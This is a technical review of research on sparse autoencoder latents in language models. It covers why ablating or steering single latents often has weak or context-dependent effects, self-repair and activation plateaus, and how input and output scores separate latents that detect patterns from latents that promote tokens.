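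Cho and colleagues measured this second kind of influence by applying the logit lens to the layers after the ablation. Removing early latents disrupted these layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as removing late latents did. Part of this difference may come from the number of layers, since a latent in layer 2 of a 26-layer model has many more layers after it than one in layer 22. Still, the result means that a small change in one logit is weak evidence that an early latent is unimportant.

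The researchers also compared families of autoencoders. For each latent, they used the logit lens at the ablated layer to rank its token among all tokens before and after removing the latent. With Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B that they also applied to a related DeepSeek model, the token's new rank was within twice its old rank for 96 to 98% of latents. With Gemma Scope, Google's set for its Gemma models, the figure was 62 to 71% in the two Gemma 2 models. Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope latents are "locally redundant", meaning that other parts of the residual stream also favour that token.

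They measured the token's rank at the layer where they removed the latent, before any later layer could make up for the loss. So although they describe the token as returning to its former rank, the result means that its rank never fell much at that layer. The test is also lenient, since a token that fell from 1,000th place to 2,000th would pass.

The Llama Scope latents have quite strong effects when measured by changes in logits instead of ranks. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one latent changed its token's final logit by more than 0.1 in 70% of 2,872 cases. This is compatible with the rank results, because a token far ahead of its competitors can lose part of a logit and keep its rank. It would therefore be misleading to call these latents redundant based on the ranks alone.

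Llama Scope and Gemma Scope were trained on different language models, so comparing them can't show that the autoencoders cause the difference. Comparing two sets of autoencoders on the same model, Gemma 3 1B, gives better evidence. Removing single-token latents had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers with the Gemma Scope autoencoders and in 18 of 25 with a set trained by another group. How much a latent matters thus seems to depend partly on how its autoencoder divides up the residual stream.

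### How many latents have almost no effect?

How much latents matter depends heavily on which ones we count, and when. On a typical token, fewer than 300 of the roughly 12 million working latents in Claude's largest autoencoder are active, and ablating an inactive latent does nothing. Well over 99.9% of latents therefore have no effect on a typical token, but this is just because the autoencoder is sparse.

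The same problem affects studies that use random latents for comparison. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a direction that a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) uses to tell true statements from false ones. Removing the whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 latents chosen from 16,384 changed it on 12.1%, and removing random latents changed it on 0.7%. This is good evidence that the chosen latents are special, but much weaker evidence about the typical active latent, because most latents picked at random from the full set would have been inactive.

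Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, came closer to testing a whole autoencoder, one with 16,384 latents trained on layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, they collected texts that activate it strongly and set it to zero at the token where it peaked. They added up the KL divergences between the model's predictions with and without the change over about ten tokens, then averaged the totals over the texts. They discarded latents with an average total below 0.05 and had 14,565 left, so about 11% of the latents had little effect even at their peak.

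The threshold of 0.05 is low. Spread evenly over ten predictions, it comes to 0.005 each, which is about the divergence between giving two words 50% each and giving them 45% and 55%. Rofin and colleagues also tested each latent at its peak, where it has the best chance of having an effect, but latents usually fire far more weakly. They write in one place that they subtracted the latent's contribution, and in another that they replaced the original vector with the decoder's output. If they replaced the vector, they also dropped the error term, and the resulting damage could have pushed some latents over the threshold. The share of latents with weak effects in ordinary use is therefore probably well above 11%.

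*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) gives some idea of what happens at more ordinary activations. Liu and Deng first used the logit lens to find latents that favour a coherent set of tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "chilled". On average, about a quarter of the latents in Gemma 2 9B and a fifth of those in Llama 3.1 8B passed their tests. They removed 100 of these latents in each of 16 layers, each at the position where it fired most strongly. Where possible, they also removed a second latent that was active at the same position and had a decoder direction of similar length, but failed all the tests.

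For latents with coherent tokens, the median KL divergence at the next token ranged from about 0.02 to 0.38, depending on the layer. If two words were equally likely, a change of this size would lower the probability of one of them from 50% to about 40% at the low end of the range and to about 14% at the high end. For the comparison latents, the median ranged from 0.0001 to 0.005, so at least half of them had almost no effect on the next token.

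Liu and Deng take this as confirmation that latents with coherent tokens have a causal effect on the output. It does confirm that, but the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two groups. They tested latents in the first group where they fired most strongly, while the comparison latents only had to be active at the same position, and removing a latent that fires weakly can't do much. The second group is therefore a poor control, but its results are closer to the typical effect of removing an active latent. Ablating randomly chosen active latents at random tokens would measure that effect more directly.

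Both results also depend on how far ahead the researchers looked. Rofin and colleagues compared each latent's effect on later tokens with its effect on the next token. The effect on later tokens was about 13,700 times as large for a latent that fires on class and method definitions in code, but only 0.002 times as large for one that fires on references to scripts and stylesheets in web pages. The first latent would appear useless in a study that checked only the next token, as Liu and Deng did.

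### When another latent carries the same information

Suppose two latents each add 1 to the input of a later unit in the model, and that unit's output equals its input up to a maximum of 1. With both latents on, the input is 2 and the output is 1. Removing either latent lowers the input to 1 but leaves the output at 1, so each latent has an ablation effect of zero. Yet removing both lowers the output to 0. Attribution also fails here. The gradient is zero for both latents because a small change to an input of 2 doesn't affect the output.

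If the later unit had no upper limit, removing one latent would lower its output from 2 to 1, and ablation would detect each latent's effect. So shared information hides a latent's effect only when the later layers respond in a way that makes up for the loss. Ablation can also overstate a latent's effect. If the later unit responds only to the amount above 1.5, its output is 0.5 with both latents on and 0 with either one missing, so each latent seems responsible for the entire effect. Researchers therefore can't work out the effect of a group of latents by adding up the effects of single ablations.

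If ablating a latent has no effect, the model could therefore do without it on that text, provided that everything else stayed in place. The model may still use the information the latent represents. Another latent could also carry that information, or the error term could, which researchers normally leave untouched.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports a latent that appears to represent words starting with S but does not activate on "short", even though the model can spell the word. On that word, a latent for "short" has by far the largest ablation effect, and it seems to carry the first-letter information as well. Someone who ablated only the "starts with S" latent would find no effect on "short" and could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the first letter there.

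*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied latents for people's names in GPT-2, using sentences like "After Anna and Paul sat down, Paul passed the salt to", where the correct answer is "Anna". When a name was the correct answer, removing its latent reduced its lead over the other name by 0.67 logits on average, while removing the latent for any other name made almost no difference. Removing fifteen name latents at once reduced the average lead only from 3.71 to 3.33 logits, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly.

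The study concludes that these latents contribute to the answer but that the model doesn't need them, even collectively. The second claim is less certain because the latents were for different names, so probably only one or two of the fifteen were relevant to the answer on any one prompt. The test was therefore not much harsher than removing a single latent. The model also favoured the right name strongly enough to lose some of its lead and still answer correctly. A lead of 3.71 logits makes the right name about 41 times as likely as the wrong one, and a lead of 3.33 still makes it 28 times as likely.

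Other groups of latents matter a great deal. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) selected latents that seemed to help a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. It removed these latents together at the last position of the prompt, kept the error term, and tested only questions that the model normally got right. Accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, depending on the task and the type of autoencoder. Removing the same number of other latents that fired about as often and as strongly caused smaller drops.

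So a model can rely heavily on a set of latents even if many of them could be removed individually with little effect. A joint ablation like this doesn't show which latents in the set matter, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical. With 300 active latents on a token, there are 44,850 pairs and nearly 4.5 million groups of three.

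## Why do some latents have weak or unexpected effects?

A latent may have little effect because the model holds the same information elsewhere, because later layers cancel a change to the latent or do not respond to it, or because the latent never fires when its concept is present. A latent may also have a strong effect that varies between contexts. These explanations can overlap and are hard to tell apart because much of the evidence comes from attention heads, neurons and toy networks rather than latents.

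### Information in several places

The sparsity penalty can encourage an autoencoder to divide one concept among several latents. Suppose the stream on the word "short" contains 3 units of a direction for "starts with S" and 4 units of a perpendicular direction for the word itself. If each direction has its own latent, the two add 3 + 4 = 7 to the penalty. A single latent pointing along their sum gives the same reconstruction and adds only $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. Training therefore favours a "short" latent that also carries the first letter, and leaves the general "starts with S" latent off on that word. *A is for Absorption* found this pattern in real autoencoders, and Bal notes that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity doesn't get rid of it. To remove the first letter completely, a researcher would have to ablate both the general latent and the latents for many individual words.

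*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives more evidence of overlap. The researchers moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some of these latents made the smaller autoencoder worse at reconstruction because it already had latents with the same function, which the researchers had to remove. Some latents in the larger autoencoder resembled several in the smaller one. The number of latents that share a concept therefore depends partly on the autoencoder. But the experiment only concerned reconstruction, so it can't show whether sharing a concept weakens each latent's effect on behaviour.

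The effect of removing latents can depend on the type of autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compared three autoencoders for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, which differ in how they limit the number of active latents. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to arbitrary sets of words, and the model had to label a new example correctly. Removing 25 latents from an ordinary ReLU autoencoder lowered accuracy by 23.5 percentage points. Removing only 9 from a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero, lowered it by 81.6 points. Across four tasks, the drops were 4 to 29 points for the ReLU autoencoder and 27 to 82 points for the other two.

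The language model was the same each time, so the difference must come from how the autoencoders divided up its activations. The ReLU autoencoder probably spread the relevant information over more latents. The study selected only latents active on at least 90% of a task's examples, so it may have missed ReLU latents that carried some of this information but were active less often.

The same information can also be present at several token positions. Attention layers copy information between positions, so by the middle of the model, some of the information about Kobe Bryant may be at tokens after his name. Ablating a latent only at the name would leave those copies in place, perhaps represented by other latents. Researchers could measure how much this matters by comparing ablation at one position with ablation at every position. This is less of a problem for steering, which usually changes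 all positions at once.

### Later layers that offset a change

Even if only one latent carries some information, later layers may make up for its loss. Researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for attention heads, the units that move information between token positions. They replaced one head's output with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what its output adds to that logit without passing through any later component:

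$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}$$

For example, suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing this contribution lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head.

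Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from the normalisation step before the logits, which divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. If the correct token has a logit of 15 and the divisor falls by 2%, its logit rises by about 0.3, which would be enough to offset a loss of that size. Ablating a latent will often shorten the stream too, so it should cause the same kind of self-repair.

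Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent self-repair isn't a reaction to damage. Suppose a latent adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron that reads the latent subtracts 0.6, for a net effect of 0.4. Ablating the latent removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.4 instead of 1. The neuron stops subtracting because the latent it reads is gone, which makes it seem to have compensated for the loss.

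They tested this in four chat models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. The researchers varied the true-or-false signal in these neurons, with a dose $\lambda$ of 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal from the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the right answer. A backup that switched on only after damage would stay flat and then rise. Instead, the contributions nearly followed straight lines:

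$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the unit's contribution when the signal is absent, and the slope $\gamma$ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 units, and 52 of these had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the signal. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that the researchers checked. They did not test latents. They also chose units connected with words for truth and falsehood, so units that oppose a signal may be less common elsewhere.

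If latents face the same kind of opposition, it would weaken steering as well as ablation, because a neuron that subtracts 0.6 for each unit of a signal also does so when a researcher adds the signal. Linear opposition therefore can't explain why forcing a latent on has an effect when removing it has none. Opposition that reached a limit might explain this, since a large enough clamp would overpower it. Ahmad and colleagues found that responses levelled off beyond $\lambda = -1$, but they never raised the signal above its normal value.

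### Later layers that ignore small changes

Later layers may also barely respond to small changes to the residual stream. In an early layer of GPT-2 small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) turned the stream vector towards random directions while keeping its length fixed (*Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*). The model's predictions barely changed until the vector had turned by about 40°. They call this flat region around a real vector an activation plateau. When they started from an artificial random vector instead, the predictions began to change at once.

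Superposition could explain plateaus. Because the directions for different concepts overlap slightly, each concept that is present produces small false readings for many others. A model could limit this interference by responding only to large readings. Latents that fire weakly would then have almost no effect, and steering would do nothing until it passed a threshold. For example, ablating a latent whose contribution is perpendicular to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long turns the stream by only about 6°. This explanation works less well for latents that fire strongly, since a model that corrects errors should still respond to concepts that are present.

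Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that the model was more sensitive to changes towards another real vector than towards a random one, which they took as a sign that the model responds most to the directions of real concepts. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later found a flaw in the test. A step from the current vector $x$ towards another vector $y$ moves along $y - x$, which removes some of $x$ as well as adding $y$. When they used the difference between two other vectors instead, real and artificial vectors gave nearly the same result. Heimersheim has since become less confident in the original finding.

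Lee and Heimersheim also tested latents by adding their decoder directions where the latents were inactive. This changed the model's predictions more than adding completely random directions did, but not always more than adding random directions with the same overall statistics as real activations. Latents from sparser autoencoders had larger effects.

A later test gives better evidence that models treat latent directions differently. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared pure directions with mixtures of two. If two perpendicular directions each leave the plateau at size 1, an even mixture leaves it at size

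$$m = 2^{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{p}}$$

where size is measured by the sine of the angle. The exponent $p$ is 2 if the model responds to mixtures as readily as to pure directions, and higher if it favours the pure ones.

For the 33 most active latents in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B, the average exponent was 2.28, compared with 2.03 to 2.05 for three sets of control directions. Directions built from pairs of contrasting texts averaged 2.42, and their exponents also stayed above 2 in five other models. For latents, the formula means a mixture needs to be only about 4% larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. The difference is consistent but small, though the researchers expect it to be larger for the model's true concepts, because latents match those imperfectly. In a toy network with known concepts, exponents of 3 to 3.4 gave a difference of 12 to 15%.

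*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the flat regions as basins, where later layers pull nearby vectors together. Between the basins, later layers push vectors apart. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant answers fell into different basins, and moving the residual stream into the refusal basin at a single token made the model refuse a harmless request.

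They also steered models from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each case so that the vector landed in the Chinese basin. This produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength. They used ordinary steering vectors, but basins would also explain why Louapre saw almost no effect from the Eiffel Tower latent below a certain strength, and why the best strength depended on the prompt.

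Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may not come from error correction. Models may instead have learned to be robust around the activations they normally produce. Combining latents also doesn't seem enough to recreate such activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations made from latents lacked the plateaus seen around real ones.

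### Latents that never fire for their concept

Researchers sometimes match a latent to a concept by checking that its decoder direction points the same way as a direction for the concept. But the encoder determines when the latent fires, so a latent can pass this check and still be inactive whenever the concept is present. Bal tested this in a toy network where the concepts' true directions were known. The network had only 8 dimensions for 32 concepts, and it kept 22 of the concepts. Bal trained two 128-latent autoencoders on it. One allowed 4 latents to be active at a time. The other allowed 13, which made it much worse at finding the concepts.

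Bal matched each concept to the latent with the closest direction, counting exactly opposite directions as close. Bal then ablated the latent with only that concept present and divided the drop in the concept's output by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio, the specificity, is high if the latent affects its own concept and little else. Bal measured the specificity of steering similarly, by forcing the latent on when the concept was absent. Bal also did a second run with stricter controls on randomness in training. The first count from that run includes only matches with a cosine of at least 0.90, where 1 means identical directions.

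| Active latents allowed | Run | Matched latents that never fired | Median specificity of ablation | Median specificity of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | First | 2 of 22 | 168.8 | 149.9 |
| 13 | First | 17 of 22 | 0 | 21.4 |
| 4 | Second | 2 of 22 | 133.8 | 37.7 |
| 13 | Second | 3 of 18 | 68.3 | 16.9 |

Bal reports in the abstract that up to 77% of the latents that passed the 0.90 test were inert. That figure comes from 17 inert latents out of 22, but that count includes many poor matches, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the test. In the second run, 3 of 18 latents (17%) were inert, which is a better estimate for the worse autoencoder.

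All five inert latents in the second run came from pairs of concepts that the network stored as opposite directions, so a latent could fire for only one of each pair. These failures occurred even with cosines above 0.98, and better training wouldn't prevent them. Bal attributes most of the failures in the first run to competition from other latents, which kept filling the 13 available places.

Bal compared latents with directions for 83 concepts in a real model, GPT-2 small. Only seven matches passed a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so some of the matches were probably meaningless.

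This mechanism can explain why ablating a latent chosen by its direction has no effect. It can't explain the weak effects that Rofin and colleagues or Cho and colleagues found, because both groups ablated active latents.

Latents can also fire at different times despite pointing the same way. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied this in models that process images. Li trained several autoencoders on the same layer from different random starting points and paired their latents by direction. Ablating the two latents in a pair had nearly the same effect on the model's output in only 12 to 70% of cases, depending on the model, layer and autoencoder size. Li measured the mismatch between their contributions at the layer itself as

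$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths, $c$ is the cosine between their directions, and $\rho$ measures how far they fire in the same places. Li counts a mismatch of up to 0.25 as a close match. Even with identical directions and equal strengths, two latents with $\rho = 0.5$ have a mismatch of 1. To get down to 0.25, they would need a $\rho$ of at least 0.875.

### Effects that change with the context

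Ablating a latent always moves the stream along the same line, but later layers can turn this movement into different changes in the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* introduced Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis to measure how much the changes vary. For each latent, the method works as follows:

1. Find up to 64 contexts in which the latent is active. At least eight must give a usable result.
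2. In each context, run the rest of the model on the autoencoder's reconstruction, with and without the latent. Subtract one set of logits from the other to get a vector with one number for each token in the vocabulary.
3. Divide each vector by its length, leaving only its direction $v_a$ for context $a$.
4. Average the cosine between every pair of directions across the $n$ contexts:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b$$

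A value of $C$ near 1 means that removing the latent has nearly the same pattern of effects everywhere. If $C$ is too low, the method checks whether the directions lie at opposite ends of one line, form a few clusters, mostly fit in a space of up to eight dimensions, or vary around their average in only a few ways.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens. If removing a latent lowers only the first token's logit in every context, $C$ is 1. If it lowers a different token's logit in each of three contexts, the three changes are perpendicular to each other and $C$ is 0, even though the latent may matter equally in all three contexts.

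The study applied this to two groups of latents in Gemma 2 2B, using the three autoencoders described earlier. One group was active in tasks that the prompt defined, such as copying a word, following a made-up rule or translating. The other helped control which country the model associated with a city. The counts below combine the three autoencoders, and a latent is counted once for each task it appears in.

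| Pattern of effects | Tasks defined in the prompt | Countries of cities |
|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | 3 (1.3%) | 25 (0.2%) |
| Opposite directions or a few clusters | 0 | 26 (0.2%) |
| A few dimensions | 3 (1.3%) | 2,032 (19.1%) |
| Scattered or high-dimensional | 74 (31.0%) | 2,589 (24.4%) |
| No pattern assigned | 159 (66.5%) | 5,960 (56.1%) |
| Total with enough data | 239 | 10,632 |

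The scattered effects in the first group are unsurprising, since a latent that helps the model copy words has to favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Scattered effects in the second group are more of a problem for steering, because a latent for a country might be expected to affect the same words in every prompt. The autoencoder's design also mattered. The effects fitted into a few dimensions for 14% of the ReLU autoencoder's country latents, compared with 36% and 30% for the other two autoencoders.

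However, the test is strict because it covers the whole vocabulary, which in Gemma 2 is about 256,000 tokens. Suppose removing a latent always lowers the logit of "France" by 1 but also changes every other logit by 0.01, up or down at random. The small changes together outweigh the large one, and $C$ comes out at about 0.04. Someone who only wanted to make the model mention France would still find this latent consistent. Dividing by length also gives equal weight to contexts where the latent barely matters and contexts where it matters a lot. More than half of the latents in each group were assigned no pattern, so the results are better evidence that uniform effects are rare than that most effects are scattered.

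The effect of turning a latent up also depends on context. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found four latents in Gemma 3 4B that made the model stop playing a character and talk about the task as an assistant. Three still worked after the model had started playing the character, but only if the steering covered part of a later user message.

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) warn that clamping a latent to the same value can have very different effects on different tokens and prompts. They therefore set the latent to a multiple of the highest activation among all latents at each token. They also blame some failed interventions on wrong labels for the latents.

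### Training that ignores effects

If many latents have weak effects because standard training doesn't take the later layers into account, training autoencoders to preserve the model's output should produce latents with stronger effects. Consistent with this, Braun and colleagues' end-to-end autoencoders, which are trained this way, needed fewer active latents than standard autoencoders.

Lee and Heimersheim tested whether the individual latents were also stronger. They added decoder directions from three GPT-2 small autoencoders, each with about 30 active latents per token, to the residual stream in equal amounts. Latents from the basic end-to-end autoencoder changed the predictions least. Latents from the version that also had to match activations in later layers had larger effects, but were still weaker than standard ones when the added amounts were small. Lee and Heimersheim had expected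 the opposite. They suggest that end-to-end training may spread directions more evenly through the space, including parts that the model's activations rarely occupy.

These results don't contradict Braun and colleagues, because Lee and Heimersheim added equal amounts of each direction where the latent was inactive. An end-to-end latent could have a weaker effect per unit and still matter more in an ordinary run if it usually adds more of its direction. Ablating both kinds of latent on text that activates them would be a fairer test of whether the model depends on them.

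Olmo and colleagues still trained their autoencoders to reconstruct activations, but used gradients from the language model to help choose which latents can be active on each token. A latent with a small activation can then be chosen if it has a large influence on the output. They reported that the resulting latents were better for steering on average. So taking effects into account during training can help, but Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that preserving the model's overall predictions doesn't guarantee that each latent will have a strong effect.

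## What separates latents that detect patterns from latents that promote tokens?

Researchers can search existing autoencoders for latents that change the output in predictable ways, instead of training autoencoders to produce latents with stronger effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed a method for this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They distinguish input-side latents, which mainly detect patterns in the text the model reads, from output-side latents, which mainly raise the probability of particular tokens. They use the logit lens to score every latent for each role.

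### Reading a decoder direction as a list of tokens

To get its logits, the model normalises the final residual stream vector and multiplies it by its unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token. In 2020, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied the same step to the stream in earlier layers, to see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. In 2024, Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin suggested applying it to a latent's decoder direction. With $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and LN for the final normalisation, the formula is

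$$\ell(d_i) = W_U^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

The result has one number per token, and the highest numbers belong to the tokens that the latent promotes most. Suppose the stream had two dimensions and a latent's decoder direction were $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the columns for "hair", "comb" and "bank" were $(1, 2)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, 0)$, their logits before normalisation would be 2.2, 1.0 and −0.6, so the latent would promote "hair" and suppress "bank".

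*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that this works because all layers share one residual stream, so a vector from a middle layer is represented in roughly the same way as the final output. But the calculation leaves out a latent's effects through later layers, and it normalises the decoder direction alone, while the model normalises the whole stream. It therefore shows which tokens a latent favours but not how much the latent would change their logits in a real run. Some tokens also rank near the top for many latents, so they reveal little about any of them. The survey describes an alternative that avoids this by choosing the tokens with the highest mutual information (a measure of how closely two things are linked) with the latent.

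### The input and output scores

Arad and colleagues keep the 20 tokens with the highest logits for each latent. Call this list $L_i$. To calculate the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the latent fires strongly, and pick out the token in each sentence where it peaks. If $T$ is the collection of these tokens, the input score is the share of them that appear in the latent's own list:

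$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in L_i\}|}{|T|}$$

For example, 37 matches in 45 sentences give a score of 0.822.

For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," with and without amplifying the latent. To amplify it, they find the highest activation of any latent at that token and add ten times this amount to the chosen latent's activation. They then find the token in $L_i$ that the model ranks highest, and combine its rank $r$ with its probability $p$. With $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

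$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p \qquad\qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}$$

The rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even the token ranked 1,000th has a factor of 0.996, and its probability can't exceed 0.1%. The second term is close to zero, because a neutral prompt rarely makes any of the 20 tokens likely. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the amplified model gives to the most likely token on the latent's list.

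Arad and colleagues pass only the decoder's output to the rest of the model, without the error term. Leaving it out probably matters little here, since the amplified latent is ten times as strong as any other. Computing each output score took about 6 seconds on one GPU, so scoring all 16,384 latents of a single autoencoder would take about 27 hours.

### "Primary" and "hair"

One of their examples is a latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 that fires on the word "primary". The five tokens it favours most are all spellings of that word. It has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Arad and colleagues amplified it while the model continued the words "She saw a". At low strength, the model wrote about a woman in black clothes. At medium strength, it wrote about a teacher responsible for teaching the woman's son. At high strength, it repeated "school" over and over, with an occasional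 "education" or "primary".

The other example is a layer 22 latent whose favoured tokens are all forms of "hair". Its input score is 0 and its output score is 0.808, so with the latent amplified, the model gave one of these tokens a probability of about 81% right after "In my experience,". At a well-chosen strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, but at a high strength it just repeated "hair".

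The input score of 0 means the latent never peaked on any of its favoured tokens in the sample. It presumably fires on words shortly before "hair", where the model is about to predict that word. Someone who labelled the latent from those earlier words alone might not connect it with hair.

Amplifying the "primary" latent had a strong effect, although Arad and colleagues conclude that it fails to steer. The later layers responded as if the previous word had been "primary", and "school" is a very likely next word after that. They also count the sentence about the teacher as showing no effect, but a teacher fits the same association, so the latent may already have been influencing the text. The output score was close to zero because amplifying the latent raised the probability of words that follow "primary", not of "primary" itself. A low output score therefore shows that a latent doesn't promote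 its own favoured tokens, but the latent may still change the output a great deal.

A high output score shows that a latent can force a certain word into the output, but it doesn't guarantee good writing. Arad and colleagues measure the score at a strength where the model may already be repeating itself, as it did with "hair", so researchers still have to find a strength at which the rest of the sentence stays coherent.

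### How the scores change with depth

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B (2,600 and 4,200 latents, respectively). In roughly the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, input scores fell to near zero and output scores rose. Latents in the middle layers tended to score low on both. There were exceptions, such as a latent for "exposure" in layer 16 of 26 with an input score of 0.8 and an output score of 0.

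Arad and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in individual neurons. Prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens, appear after about half of a model's depth, while neurons in early layers depend more on nearby input tokens. Researchers had identified prediction neurons from the shape of their logit lens results, without the intervention that the output score uses.

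Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) reported something similar about Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied units of a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the model's neurons, so their results are only indirect evidence about residual stream latents. They gave the model the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, and measured how many of the units active on one version were also active on another. The overlap was small in the first and last layers and larger in the middle. This makes sense if early units mostly represent the words in the input, late units represent the words about to be output, and middle units represent meanings that don't depend on the language.

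Part of the rise in output scores comes from how the score works. After the last layer, no further layers can change what a latent adds to the residual stream. If the latent is strong enough, the stream points almost entirely along the latent's decoder direction, and the model's logits become nearly identical to the logit lens result. The output score then mostly measures how strongly the decoder direction promotes one token over the others. In earlier layers, the score also depends on whether later layers preserve that effect. Late latents could therefore score higher even if they were no more important to the model than early ones.

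The high input scores in early layers raise a different problem, because the logit lens is reputed to give meaningless results there. Arad and colleagues reply that their early latents often have readable token lists. For example, a latent in layer 1 fires on "cleared" and "clearing" and favours other forms of the same word. Another in layer 0 fires on "in" at the end of words like "elastin" and favours tokens that begin with "in".

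These lists are readable partly because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors into logits. In an early layer, the stream still contains much of the current token's starting vector. A latent that detects "primary" therefore tends to have a decoder direction close to the vector for "primary", and the logit lens returns "primary". The list is accurate, but it shows the word the model has just read, not the word it will write next. This closeness to the current token may extend well beyond the first few layers. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that residual stream vectors at every layer closely resembled the vectors the model produces for single tokens, often the latest one, and that latents were organised around the most common short sequences of tokens.

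Llama 3.1 8B provides a test of this explanation because it uses separate matrices at the start and the end. Liu and Deng applied the logit lens to each latent's decoder direction. They also computed $W_E\,w_i$, which compares the latent's encoder weights $w_i$ with the starting vector of every token, stored in $W_E$. This second method shows which input tokens are likely to activate the latent. They then counted how many latents had a coherent set of top tokens under each method.

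In Llama, the logit lens found coherent tokens for almost no latents in the first layers, but for more than half by the last layer. The encoder method found them for a very high share of latents in the first layers and almost none after the first third of the model. In the two Gemma 2 models, both methods found many coherent latents at the start, fewer in the middle and more again at the end.

The shift from detecting tokens to promoting them occurs in both model families, but the logit lens can't reveal the detection stage in Llama. Arad and colleagues tested only Gemma 2. If they had applied their input score to Llama, many early latents would probably have scored near zero even though they reliably detect particular words. To use the score on a model like Llama, researchers would need to replace the decoder's token list with the encoder's.

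Liu and Deng's ablations suggest that the logit lens is informative about a latent's normal effects, at least where it gives a coherent list of tokens. Removing such a latent changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. For the comparison latents, which may have been firing more weakly, the median was 0.02 to 0.13.

### Latents that score high on both

Most of the latents that Arad and colleagues sampled had at least one of their two scores near zero. A few hybrids scored high on both and behaved oddly when amplified. The examples below are from Gemma 2 2B.

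| Layer | Main favoured token | Input score | Output score | Word that the model inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | "have" | 0.911 | 0.126 | "been" |
| 13 | "enter" | 0.778 | 0.387 | "into" |
| 17 | "long" | 0.867 | 0.354 | "term" |
| 18 | "contact" | 0.867 | 0.215 | "lenses" |
| 20 | "mission" | 0.867 | 0.299 | "statement" |

With the "contact" latent amplified, the model wrote about "the lenses of the lenses" and never used "contact". This looks like the same mechanism as with "primary" and "school", since the model again wrote a word that often follows the one the latent detects. But "lenses" counted towards the output score because it was among the 20 tokens on the "contact" latent's list, while "school" was presumably not on the list for "primary". If so, these hybrids may just be input-side latents whose lists happen to include a common next word.

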